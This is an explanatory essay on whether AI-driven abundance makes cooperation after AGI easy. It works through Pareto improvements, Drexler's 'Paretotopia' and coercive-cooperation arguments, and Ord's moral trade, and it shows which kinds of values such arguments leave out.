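# Abundance and Pareto-improvement arguments for cooperation after AGI, and the values they leave out

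## What is a Pareto improvement, and what would AI-created wealth change?

Several writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) argue that it will create enough wealth for rival groups and countries all to end up far better off than today. They conclude that a peaceful settlement should be easy to reach, since nobody has to lose. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the word "Paretotopia" for reachable futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Other writers propose moral trade, in which people with different moral views make an exchange that each side thinks improves the world or better meets its duties. Both proposals draw on an idea from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), who wanted to compare social arrangements without weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

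Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by each party's own judgement. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no such improvement is possible. For example, if A and B own 50 sacks of grain each and care only about having more, neither can gain a sack unless the other loses one, so the division is efficient. A 99–1 split is efficient for the same reason, which shows that an efficient division can be unfair. It would be inefficient for A and B to hold 45 sacks each while ten rot in a barn, or to burn 20 sacks in a fight over the rest. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) counts losses like these, from wasted resources and forfeited gains from cooperation, as inefficiencies.

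If the stock grows to 10,000 sacks, any division that leaves both parties with at least 50 sacks, and at least one of them with more, is a Pareto improvement over the old holdings. Giving each party 5,000 sacks qualifies, as does giving A 9,950 and B 50. Before the growth, no Pareto improvements were possible, but now A's share can be anything from 0.5% to 99.5%. All of these divisions are also efficient as long as no grain is wasted, so neither concept helps A and B choose among them. They can agree that the growth is welcome and still disagree about how to divide the 9,900 additional sacks.

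That example used the old holdings as the baseline, the situation against which people measure "better off" and "worse off". Other baselines are possible. If A and B would fight without a deal and end up with 20 sacks each, a deal that gives B 30 leaves B better off than the fight would, though B has 50 today. If B could instead expect 3,000 sacks from the growth without a deal, an offer of 1,000 is a loss. People dispute which baseline is right, and the answer shapes the settlement. The phrase "by each party's own judgement" also matters. If B cannot bear to be much poorer than A, the 9,950–50 split makes B worse off, even though B has as much grain as before.

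### Utility and diminishing returns

Counting sacks leaves out how much the sacks are worth to the people who get them. Economists use utility for this, a number that is higher the more someone prefers an outcome. With most goods each further unit adds less utility than the one before, and that is what economists mean by diminishing returns, or diminishing marginal utility. A common textbook formula is the logarithm, u = ln(x), where x is the amount someone has and every doubling of x adds the same amount of utility. For A, going from 50 sacks to 5,000 adds ln(100), about 4.6. Going on from 5,000 to 9,950 adds ln(1.99), about 0.69. Both steps are 4,950 sacks long, but the second is worth less than a sixth as much as the first. (The logarithm is a convenience. Real people's returns may fall faster or slower than this, and nobody has a good way of measuring them at a hundred times present wealth.)

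Diminishing returns also make people dislike gambles. Bostrom and colleagues think this holds for power as well as money. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power, even though the expected number of lives is one in either case.

### Five kinds of value

Some things people care about don't follow such a curve. A satiable value is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. Someone who wants every child in town vaccinated needs a certain number of doses and nurses, and beyond that a bigger budget barely helps. With a linear value, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. Someone who wants as much forest as possible may value each additional thousand hectares as much as the first. Linear values can also be self-interested.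 *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of someone who prefers 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

A positional value depends on having more than others, regardless of how much one has. If someone wants the biggest house on the street, doubling the size of every house doesn't help. A universalist value is one whose holder wants it respected everywhere, including in communities that reject it. Many people who think it is wrong to hit children also object when other people do it, in other countries, and would not be satisfied with a rule that covered only households that already agreed. A collective value is one that a group realises together, such as speaking a shared language. The last speaker of a language may own every book ever printed in it but can't have a conversation in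 it.

These kinds of value overlap. "Satiable" and "linear" describe how much extra resources help satisfy a value, while the other three terms describe whether it depends on rank, how widely it applies, and whether it needs a group. Someone who wants torture abolished everywhere holds a universalist value that might take very few resources to satisfy, if the people who practise torture would stop.

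One person can also hold several kinds of preference at once. A woman may want a warm house, a better job title than her brother's, an end to torture everywhere, a full choir on Sundays and as much forest as the planet will carry. According to Forethought, most people have self-interested preferences, whose returns usually fall quickly, and altruistic ones, whose returns fall slowly or not at all. A poor person spends mainly on the self-interested ones. As she gets richer, more of each extra dollar goes to the preferences whose returns fall most slowly, which may or may not be altruistic. Her behaviour can therefore change a great deal without any change in her values.

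### How much wealth is at issue

Estimates of how fast the stock could grow are based mainly on economics, while estimates of its maximum size are based on physics. Bostrom and colleagues expect that with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, growth rates would rise "plausibly by several orders of magnitude", or several factors of ten.

They also calculate what it would take to give each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year. This would cost about $304 trillion a year. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one converts currencies. That is roughly six doublings. World output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take some two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom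 they cite, expects output to double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains.

Newer estimates are similar. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the doubling time of industrial output at a few years or even months, once AI and robots can replace almost all skilled human labour. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly an economy with fully automated labour could reproduce its own machinery. It finds that physical output could double roughly every year.

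Many informed people don't expect such growth soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in 28 years, and six doublings take about 170. The survey does not flatly contradict the faster figures, because its respondents gave their overall expectation, whereas the input-output estimate assumes full automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. That still seems about right, since forecasts of growth of several orders of magnitude depend on the large assumption of full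 automation.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the power available to a civilisation at each scale. Dividing those figures by the 12 trillion watts humanity uses now shows how many times larger our power use could physically become.

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of present human use | Doublings to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10^17 | about 17,000 | 14 |
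| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | about 3 × 10^13 | 45 |
| All starlight in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | about 3 × 10^24 | 81 |
| All starlight in the region humanity could ever affect | 4 × 10^46 | about 3 × 10^33 | 111 |

If energy use doubled every year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within half a century. Growth could not continue at that pace through the last two rows of the table. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that no ship can travel faster than light, so past a certain point a civilisation cannot add new stars fast enough to keep growing exponentially. It may still be able to reach the galaxies, but that would take billions of years.

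Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10^18 to 10^20. Shared among eight billion people, even the lower figure comes to more than 100 million stars each. The estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which argues that a civilisation already spread across many stars could launch ships to the whole reachable universe with a modest amount of energy. Ord's newer estimate is a thousand times higher. Because space is expanding, light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in that sphere, with 10^21 to 10^23 stars. This is an upper bound, since it assumes travel at the speed of light. Ships travelling at a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far in every direction and so reach a thousandth of the matter, which happens to bring Ord's range down to the older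 one. Delay matters much less than speed. Each year of waiting puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range, and Ord sees no great reason to rush.

All these star counts assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space, keeps a constant density. That assumption looks less certain than it did in 2021, because DESI, a large survey of galaxy distances, has found signs that dark energy changes over time. According to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), the signs reach a significance of about three sigma when combined with other data, which is suggestive but short of the five sigma that physicists usually want before they announce a discovery. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits one simple model to the data and finds a 93.8% probability that the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses, but that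 percentage holds only within the model and its starting assumptions. If something like this were true, we would need to recalculate the number of reachable stars and the time available for using them, but not the figures for the Sun and the Earth.

### Two claims

The first claim is that abundance on this scale makes agreement easy. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the argument that when total wealth grows by orders of magnitude, a larger share adds little compared with the losses and dangers of fighting for it. The essay lists the assumptions behind this argument, including that the parties get diminishing returns from wealth and care more about absolute gains than about relative position.

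The second claim criticises the framing itself. Critics can say that describing a good future as one where everyone gains on what they have now favours values that are easily satisfied, that depend on present holdings and that individuals hold separately. Values that concern rank, apply to everyone or belong to a group would then count for less or be left out. Both claims could be true, since people whose values the agreement serves may readily agree to it.

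## How does Drexler's "Paretotopia" argument work?

Drexler gave the best-known version of the claim that abundance makes agreement easy in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He restated it in a 2024 essay with the same title for his online series *AI Prospects*. Both start from competition for resources because that looks like the hardest case for cooperation, since whatever one side gains from a fixed stock, the other side loses. Drexler argues that even here, most of the reason to fight disappears if both sides expect the stock to grow enormously, and soon enough to affect their decisions now.

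Timing matters because economies are already growing. World growth has hovered around 3.5% a year, and at that rate output takes about 12 years to rise by half and 200 years to rise a thousandfold. Nobody plans a war or a treaty that far ahead, but Drexler thinks AI could bring thousandfold growth within the period that decision-makers do plan for. *The Platform*, another essay in the series, attributes this growth to AI speeding up every stage of making things, from design and testing to production, installation and repair. Since factories are also products, they would get cheaper and quicker to build too. The factor of 1000 is his illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on that exact figure.

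### Two parties and a growing stock

Suppose again that A and B own 50 sacks of grain each. (Drexler's diagrams are equivalent, but show two parties dividing one unit of "stuff".) If the total rises by half, to 150 sacks, an equal split gives them 75 each. If A takes 90% instead, A has 135 and B has 15, far fewer than B started with. Drexler grants that growth of this size still gives both parties strong reasons to fight over their shares.

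If the total rises a thousandfold, to 100,000 sacks, and A takes 90%, B still gets 10,000, which is 200 times B's original 50. At fivefold growth, a tenth of the total is exactly 50 sacks, so B prefers the 90–10 split only if the total grows by more than that. With less growth, B would rather keep the original 50 sacks and let A take all of the growth. Drexler points out this reversal in the talk.

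He then converts sacks into utility using ln(x), where x is a person's holdings divided by the 50 sacks they began with, so the starting point has a utility of ln(1) = 0. At 1.5-fold growth, an equal split gives A a utility of ln(1.5) = 0.41. Taking 90% instead would add ln(1.8) = 0.59, which is more than the equal split itself is worth. At 1000-fold growth, the equal split is worth ln(1000) = 6.91, but taking 90% would still add only 0.59. The gain is the same at any total because 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. Even taking every sack would add only ln(2), or about 0.69.

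According to a footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of the series, under logarithmic utility and greatly expanded gains, the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes while the shared interest in achieving the gains grows. The second claim is right, but the first is wrong if taken literally, because a bigger share adds as much utility as it did before the gains expanded. That addition is small only relative to the 6.91 that A can get by sharing. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that trying to get the extra 0.59 would put the 6.91 at risk.

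### How confident would a grabber have to be?

Drexler argues that "greed brings risk". An attempt to take nearly everything creates opposition that a moderate claim would not, and a party could lose more in the resulting conflict than it would gain from the bigger share. He concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that looks at least reasonably fair to the others.

He puts no numbers on the risk, but the model is simple enough to supply some. Assume that A can have an equal split for certain, that a grab for 90% succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails the growth never comes and both parties are back to 50 sacks. Take log utility and 1000-fold growth:

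- Sharing is worth ln(1000) = 6.91.
- A successful grab gives A 90,000 sacks, 1,800 times the starting amount, which is worth ln(1800) = 7.50.
- A failed grab is worth ln(1) = 0.
- On average the grab is therefore worth 7.50p, which beats 6.91 only if p is above 6.91 ÷ 7.50 = 0.92.

A would need to be more than 92% sure of winning. At 1.5-fold growth, the same calculation gives 0.41 ÷ 0.99, so a 41% chance of winning is enough.

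The threshold changes with the utility function. The table includes a bounded function, 1 − 1/x, which stays below 1 however rich A becomes, and one for a person who cares only about their share of the total.

| What A's utility equals | 1.5-fold growth | 10-fold growth | 1000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings (linear): x | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Logarithm of holdings: ln(x) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
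| Bounded: 1 − 1/x | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |
| A's share of the total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is the chance of success above which a grab beats sharing. Most of the rise in this threshold comes from the early growth. With log utility, tenfold growth already raises it to 0.80, so the argument could still hold if growth turns out to be much smaller than projected.

Abundance does much less to restrain people with linear values. The chance of success they require before gambling never rises above 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, so someone who values each hectare of forest as much as the last would gamble on a 60% chance no matter how rich the world was about to become. Someone who cares only about their share would gamble on any chance of success, partly because the set-up assumes that a failed grab leaves A with the same half that sharing would have given. If failure left A with a tenth of the total, such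 a person would want at least even odds. But they would want the same odds at every level of growth, so abundance would still make no difference to them.

### What a failed grab destroys

The rising thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that a failed grab wipes out the growth. Suppose instead that the stock grows whatever happens, and that a failed grab leaves B with 90% of it and A with 10%. With log utility, A then needs a 73% chance of success (ln 5 ÷ ln 9) whether the stock grows 1.5-fold or 1000-fold, because the size of the growth cancels out of the calculation. If A still gets half of the enlarged stock after a failed grab, the threshold is zero.

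Suppose the conflict is so destructive that a failed grab leaves A with 5 sacks, a tenth of what A has today. At 1000-fold growth, the log threshold rises only from 0.92 to 0.94. At 1.5-fold growth, it doubles from 0.41 to 0.82. A sufficiently terrible war is therefore a strong deterrent even without abundance. Abundance adds a reason to avoid the much larger class of conflicts that would do no worse than stop the growth.

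Drexler gives global destruction as an example of what conflict might lead to, which is fair for conflict between nuclear powers. The argument also seems strong wherever a fight would wreck the factories and trade that the growth depends on. It seems weak as a reason not to attempt a takeover that would leave them running, because a faction that tried to seize a government overnight might put very little of the growth at risk, even if it failed.

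A party can also want to avoid a fight without offering a fair share. Suppose A announces it will take 90% of the 100,000 sacks, and B must either accept 10,000 or fight for half, with both back to 50 sacks if B fails. Accepting is worth ln(200) = 5.30 to B, and winning half is worth 6.91, so B should fight only if its chance of winning is above 77%. Even an offer of 1%, or 1,000 sacks, is worth taking unless that chance is above 43%. Abundance makes B as cautious about resisting as it makes A about grabbing, and a party willing to move first and seem immovable can exploit that. Drexler's conclusion that the best aim is a roughly fair division therefore depends on the other parties resisting unfair offers, perhaps out of anger or to protect their reputation, even when they would do better by his arithmetic to give in.

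### Confidence in winning

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no state can be sure enough of winning to meet a 92% threshold. Experts disagree about what AI systems can do now, let alone in two years, and automated AI research makes sudden leaps more likely. States also know too little about what their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it came to light in 2023. Weapons tend to perform unpredictably in real wars, and nobody has seen a war in which both sides use AI to adapt.

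Drexler allows that one side might eventually pull so far ahead that the outcome became clear. But he thinks this would be dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose everything might strike first. So A could become less likely to survive the race even as it grew more confident of winning.

This is a good argument about how confident leaders ought to be before they grab, but whether they do will depend on how confident they feel. Drexler expects rivals to interpret the same uncertain situation very differently. Leaders who discount his growth estimates, or who think only about next year's share, also have a confidence threshold far below 92%.

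### Coercive cooperation

*Coercive Cooperation* (2025), published two weeks later, uses a payoff table to address why states race if sharing is so much better than fighting. Each of two great powers can seek either cooperation, defined here as a world where both can defend themselves, or domination, the ability to defeat the other. Drexler calls the numbers stylised. The first figure in each cell is A's payoff.

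| | B seeks cooperation | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks cooperation** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100? for both |

The small difference between 95 and 100 reflects the Paretotopia argument that, with so much to go round, winning everything is hardly better than getting a share. Yet in the table, A does better by seeking domination whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 instead of 95. If B seeks domination, A might win the race by doing the same but would certainly lose by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides usually race.

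Drexler says that well-informed, rational states would choose cooperation if they had confidence in each other, and his argument depends mostly on that condition. Confidence changes the game when B can see a bid for domination coming and respond to it, because A can then no longer count on the +100. If A wins the ensuing race with probability p and otherwise loses 100, the bid beats cooperation only when 100p − 100(1 − p) is more than 95, which means p must be above 0.975.

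Drexler thinks states don't try this mainly because they believe it is impossible. They assume that no defence could work well enough to make cooperation safe, and they will not accept subordination, so an arms race looks like the only option. He finds this assumption odd in people who believe superintelligent AI could do almost anything else. Other obstacles are military institutions that exist to win and the fear that a rival will exploit any restraint.

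Drexler's proposed remedy is "coercive cooperation", which means pushing an adversary towards an arrangement that benefits both sides, whereas ordinary coercion tries to extract a concession. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish, and others may doubt it if carrying it out would also hurt whoever made it, as with a promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike. A warning describes what someone would do anyway out of self-interest, such as defending their own country if attacked. Drexler wants states to warn each other that continuing the race risks ruin for both, and he would welcome the same pressure in return.

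Drexler adds that a state signals hostile intent if it understands that mutual defence is feasible and still refuses it. In practice, this signal could be hard to read. State B might refuse because it doubts the defences would work, or because it suspects that state A designed the plan to favour itself, and to A either refusal would look much like hostility. If A then arms in response, B has more reason to be suspicious.

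According to a footnote, the difference of five points covers only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of reclaiming sacred national soil. The result is quite sensitive to how much these are worth. If recovering a lost province made victory worth 200 to A and nothing else changed, A would need only a 65% chance of winning.

### One decision or many

Drexler attaches conditions to the argument, and the one that affects the arithmetic most is that people must see the whole expansion as a single choice. He warns in the 2024 essay that facing one transformative choice differs from facing a string of small ones. In the two-party model, someone with log utility who considers a thousandfold increase all at once needs a 92% chance of success before a grab is worthwhile. The same increase amounts to about 17 successive increases of 50%. If the person considers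 each of these separately and ignores the later ones, a 41% chance is enough every time. With annual growth of 3.5% and a horizon of one year, a 6% chance is enough.

Fast growth does less to discourage a grab when leaders look only a short way ahead. Even if output doubled every year, as AI Frontiers estimates for an economy with fully automated labour, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. A leader who looked only one year ahead would attempt a grab if its chance of success were above 54%. The argument therefore persuades only people who foresee most of the growth and believe that a fight now would forfeit it.

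This is why much of the 2018 talk is about persuasion. Drexler complained that the technologies policymakers found credible did not overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic. He planned to start with milder scenarios that serious people would discuss, such as wider automation and very cheap solar power, and to work out draft agreements through "track two" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries). Governments would then have an alternative ready when events discredited the old assumptions. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) develops this into a "late pivot", in which states keep competing for now but prepare plans to switch to joint defence once the risks become obvious.

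*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls Drexler's approach "strategic judo" because he wants to arrange matters so that powerful people pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also lists, as a question to explore, which concrete actions would be steps towards a Paretotopian world. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives. A late pivot leaves more opportunity for such a scramble than an early one.

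Another of Drexler's conditions concerns logarithmic utility. He asks us to imagine someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. Under log utility, getting $200,000 instead of $100,000 is worth as much to this person as getting $200 million instead of $100 million. Most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that how much an outcome seems to matter depends on a person's present situation, and that utility functions which ignore it are misleading at this scale.

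Correcting for this strengthens his case at first. The bounded function in the table is probably closer than the logarithm to how most people today feel about their own consumption, and it makes a grab look even worse. But A and B's point of view will change once they are used to having 50,000 sacks each. Another doubling may then look as attractive to them as it does to someone on $100,000 now, and a division that once seemed hardly worth arguing about could become worth fighting over.

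### Power and defence

In the 2024 essay, Drexler lists some features of a rich world that would reduce tensions further. Some desires can be fully satisfied, and a growing part of the economy would consist of non-rivalrous goods, such as software or recorded songs, which one person can use without leaving less for others. He is more guarded about status, and thinks abundance can soften concern with rank "to some degree" because large gaps in wealth are compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. In the talk, he even proposed leaving relative wealth as it is, with starships for the billionaires and orbital spacecraft for the poor. He says the desire for power over other people "remains problematic". Abundance doesn't help with that, because one person can have power over another only if the other lacks it.

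Power matters even to people who don't want it for its own sake. If A's 90,000 sacks could pay for an army that takes B's 10,000, then B's share is worth less than 5.30, because B may not keep it. B would have to care about A's share to stay safe. Resources would then behave like a positional good for everyone, and the threshold for a grab would fall towards the bottom row of the table. Drexler accepts this. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and the argument as a whole requires that a poorer party can defend itself against a much richer one.

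Drexler believes that defence can hold even when states have unequal resources. People usually ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, but he thinks this question wrongly assumes that both get built on a similar scale. With enough productive capacity, he argues, states could agree to deploy defensive systems in overwhelming numbers and check that nobody was building offensive ones. The checking would rely on structured transparency, which *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes as revealing particular facts while keeping others secret. The United States and the Soviet Union did this on a small scale when they let each other inspect missile sites under strict limits. In the 2024 essay on Paretotopia, Drexler asserts that defence can hold but leaves the full case for elsewhere. So far it is a claim about what future engineering could achieve, and the whole argument depends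 on it more than on any assumption about utility.

Drexler regards competition for resources as the original cause of war, with religion, ethnicity and grievance added over the millennia, so he does not think it explains all wars. He writes that even if this competition vanished completely, its effects would persist indefinitely.

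## What can moral trade add when people's values differ?

Drexler's argument is about parties who want more of the same resources. Many bitter disputes are instead about right and wrong, such as whether abortion is murder, and more wealth doesn't settle them. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) argues that such disagreements can themselves make gains from trade possible. Just as two children can both gain by swapping packed lunches if each prefers the other's, adults with different moral views can both gain by swapping commitments.

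In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering that modern meat production causes. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poor. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and that either can end the deal at any time. Because Paul changes his diet, Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to the poor, which he considers well worth the inconvenience. Victoria also cares about poverty, but not enough to give that much without the deal. She accepts it because it roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

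Both gain because each cares strongly about something the other can provide with little sacrifice. Suppose Paul would give up meat for a year if that sent at least $150 to the poor, and Victoria would pay up to $600 for one more vegetarian. Any donation between $150 and $600 then leaves both better off by their own judgement. As with the sacks of grain, the idea of a Pareto improvement doesn't determine which figure they should choose, and Ord leaves that to bargaining theory.

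Trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both would do better to send the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if each believes their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two donations together are worth $500 to their own side, and should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side. Even someone who thought the other side's $1,000 would achieve nothing should agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good, because the deal redirects the other person's money as well as their own.

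Sometimes no single option is better for both people than working separately. Ord imagines two people who would get more done on a Sunday afternoon if they teamed up. But each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable than their own that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. If there are many Sundays, they can take turns. If there is only one, they can toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose can redirect some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

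### Trust

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, a problem Ord calls one of factual trust. As in ordinary commerce, the parties can check on each other from time to time, or leave money with a third party and forfeit it if they break their word. Their moral views may also matter. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to break a promise makes a reliable partner, whereas a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may conclude it is right to cheat if nobody would find out.

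Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria needs to believe that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal, and Paul needs to believe that she would not have increased her giving anyway. They may not know this about themselves. A contract that binds them to act can't show what they would have done without it. Longer deals make the problem worse, since nobody can know whether Paul would still have been eating meat in twenty years.

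The same uncertainty gives people a reason to behave badly. Someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That reason seems insufficient, because each offer might do some good by the buyer's own values while the general expectation of offers encourages the bad behaviour. No single buyer can end that expectation by withdrawing.

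### People outside the deal

A deal that both parties think improves the world may make it worse in the eyes of others. Ord accepts this, but thinks such losses are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. The best-known practical case he gives is vote trading. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore supporters in safe states.

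Economists have studied vote trading for decades, and their findings are less encouraging. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes an example by the political scientists Riker and Brams, in which three voters vote on six proposals by majority rule. The table shows what each proposal is worth to each voter if it passes, and a proposal that fails is worth nothing.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
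|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Each proposal has two supporters, so without trading, all six pass and every voter gets 2. But voter 2 can give voter 3 a vote on X in exchange for a vote on Y, so that both proposals fail. Voters 2 and 3 each get rid of a proposal worth −4 and lose one worth 2, for a gain of 2. Voter 1 wanted both proposals and loses 6. Voters 1 and 2 then make a similar trade over W and Z, as do voters 1 and 3 over T and V. All six proposals have then failed, and each voter has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, ending with 0 instead of 2.

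This is an extreme case, but Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, finds a similar tendency in a model of voters who don't know what their trading partners want. Trades usually lower the group's total welfare, though there are exceptions, depending on how strongly voters tend to feel about each issue.

Trading votes is an unusually bad case because whatever passes applies to everyone, whereas Paul's diet affects far fewer people who had no say in the deal. Still, the more a moral trade decides for third parties, the less we can presume that it improves things overall, and a deal to divide up galaxies would decide a lot for people who took no part in it.

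### Would people agree to it?

Some trades of this kind already happen on a larger scale. In the draft political economy paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), Pelc describes a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon in return. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

Trades between political opponents have less of a track record. Repledge, a website set up for the 2012 US election, was meant to match donations to one main party with donations to the other and send the money to charity instead, much as Rebecca and Christopher do. It closed before any trades took place. Ord attributes the closure to unresolved legal questions, on which the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the plan, but the project lacked funds.

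Pelc tested the idea in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans. Participants imagined having $100 to give to their own political side, while someone on the other side had $100 to give to theirs. They could agree that both would give the money to a non-political cause instead. In the first survey, 86% accepted when the money was for Democratic or Republican causes, and 73% when it was for pro-choice or pro-life groups. Pelc designed the second survey to make the deal less appealing. It ran in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and named public parks as the shared cause instead of a charity the participant had chosen. Even so, 83% accepted, as did 78% of those with strong partisan views.

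Participants in the first survey also gave their main reservation about the deal. When it concerned party donations, 27% said they didn't trust the other person to keep it, and 18% chose a moral objection, either that the deal would betray their beliefs or that people should not make deals about such beliefs. When it concerned abortion, 23% chose distrust and 29% chose a moral objection. Pelc had expected a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes to make the idea seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept.

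The acceptance rates are impressive, but the choices were hypothetical, so saying yes cost nothing. Pelc's formal model suggests that cheating would be a serious problem with real money. In the model, a side gains γ in utility for each dollar its own party receives, loses γ for each dollar the other party receives, and gains α for each dollar that goes to parks, where γ measures how strongly the side feels.

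- If both give $100 to their parties, the donations cancel and each side gets 0.
- If both give to parks, each side gets 200α.
- If one side cheats and gives to its party while the other keeps the deal, the cheat gets 100γ + 100α.

An honest deal is worth 200α to a side however strongly it feels, so fanatics have as much to gain from it as moderates. Pelc infers instead that stronger convictions make the trade less attractive. Stronger convictions do increase the temptation to cheat, and cheating benefits a side whenever γ is greater than α. An enforceable deal could therefore appeal to the people most likely to break an unenforceable one.

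It is unclear whether trading makes opponents more tolerant of each other. The 2025 draft reports no statistically significant effect, but the abstract of a later version, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, says the evidence suggests there is an effect.

### Dividing the galaxies

Ord doubts that moral trade could produce gains on the scale of ordinary trade, but Forethought sees potential for enormous gains in the far future. Suppose most people hold common-sense moral views, and a good society within our own galaxy would give them nearly everything they want. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible to exist. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take the rest of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies. Each group would then get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

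Some of today's reasons for trading may fade. For instance, investors with superintelligent advisers might agree more about what shares will be worth. But groups could still trade because they want different things, such as planets to live on or beautiful regions of space to preserve, or because they differ in how long they are willing to wait or how much risk they accept. Forethought expects superintelligence to make deals easy to find and negotiate, and to allow contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust (whether each side will do what it promised), but not obviously that of counterfactual trust (whether it would have done the same without the deal). Binding commitments might also help people make threats.

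### Who gets the gains?

Imagine two groups, H and L, divide all reachable resources. H has satiable values, and 1% of the resources gives it everything it wants. L has linear values, so each 1% of the resources gives it 1% of what it wants.

| | H's resources | L's resources | How much of its aims H achieves | How much of its aims L achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
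| After trade | 1% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The trade is a Pareto improvement, but the whole gain goes to L because H already had everything it wanted. H gives up 49% of the reachable universe and gets nothing it values, so it isn't clear why H would agree. If H has an unmet wish that L could grant, perhaps about how L behaves in its own territory, H is in a strong position to insist on it, because H loses nothing if the talks fail. The example also assumes that H's wants stay small.

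In another case, a second linear group, M, replaces H. L wants to fill space with bliss, M wants to fill it with wisdom, and each regards the other's project as worthless. An equal split gives each group 50% of what it wants. Any other division takes from one group exactly what it gives the other, so no redivision can help both.

They can still gain if some use of resources serves both views at once. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society of beings who have plenty of both. If the hybrid is 80% as efficient for each group as its own favourite use, and they devote everything to it, both get 80% instead of 50%. If it were nearly 100% as efficient, L and M would be resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. H and L are also resource-compatible,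 but because H needs so little.

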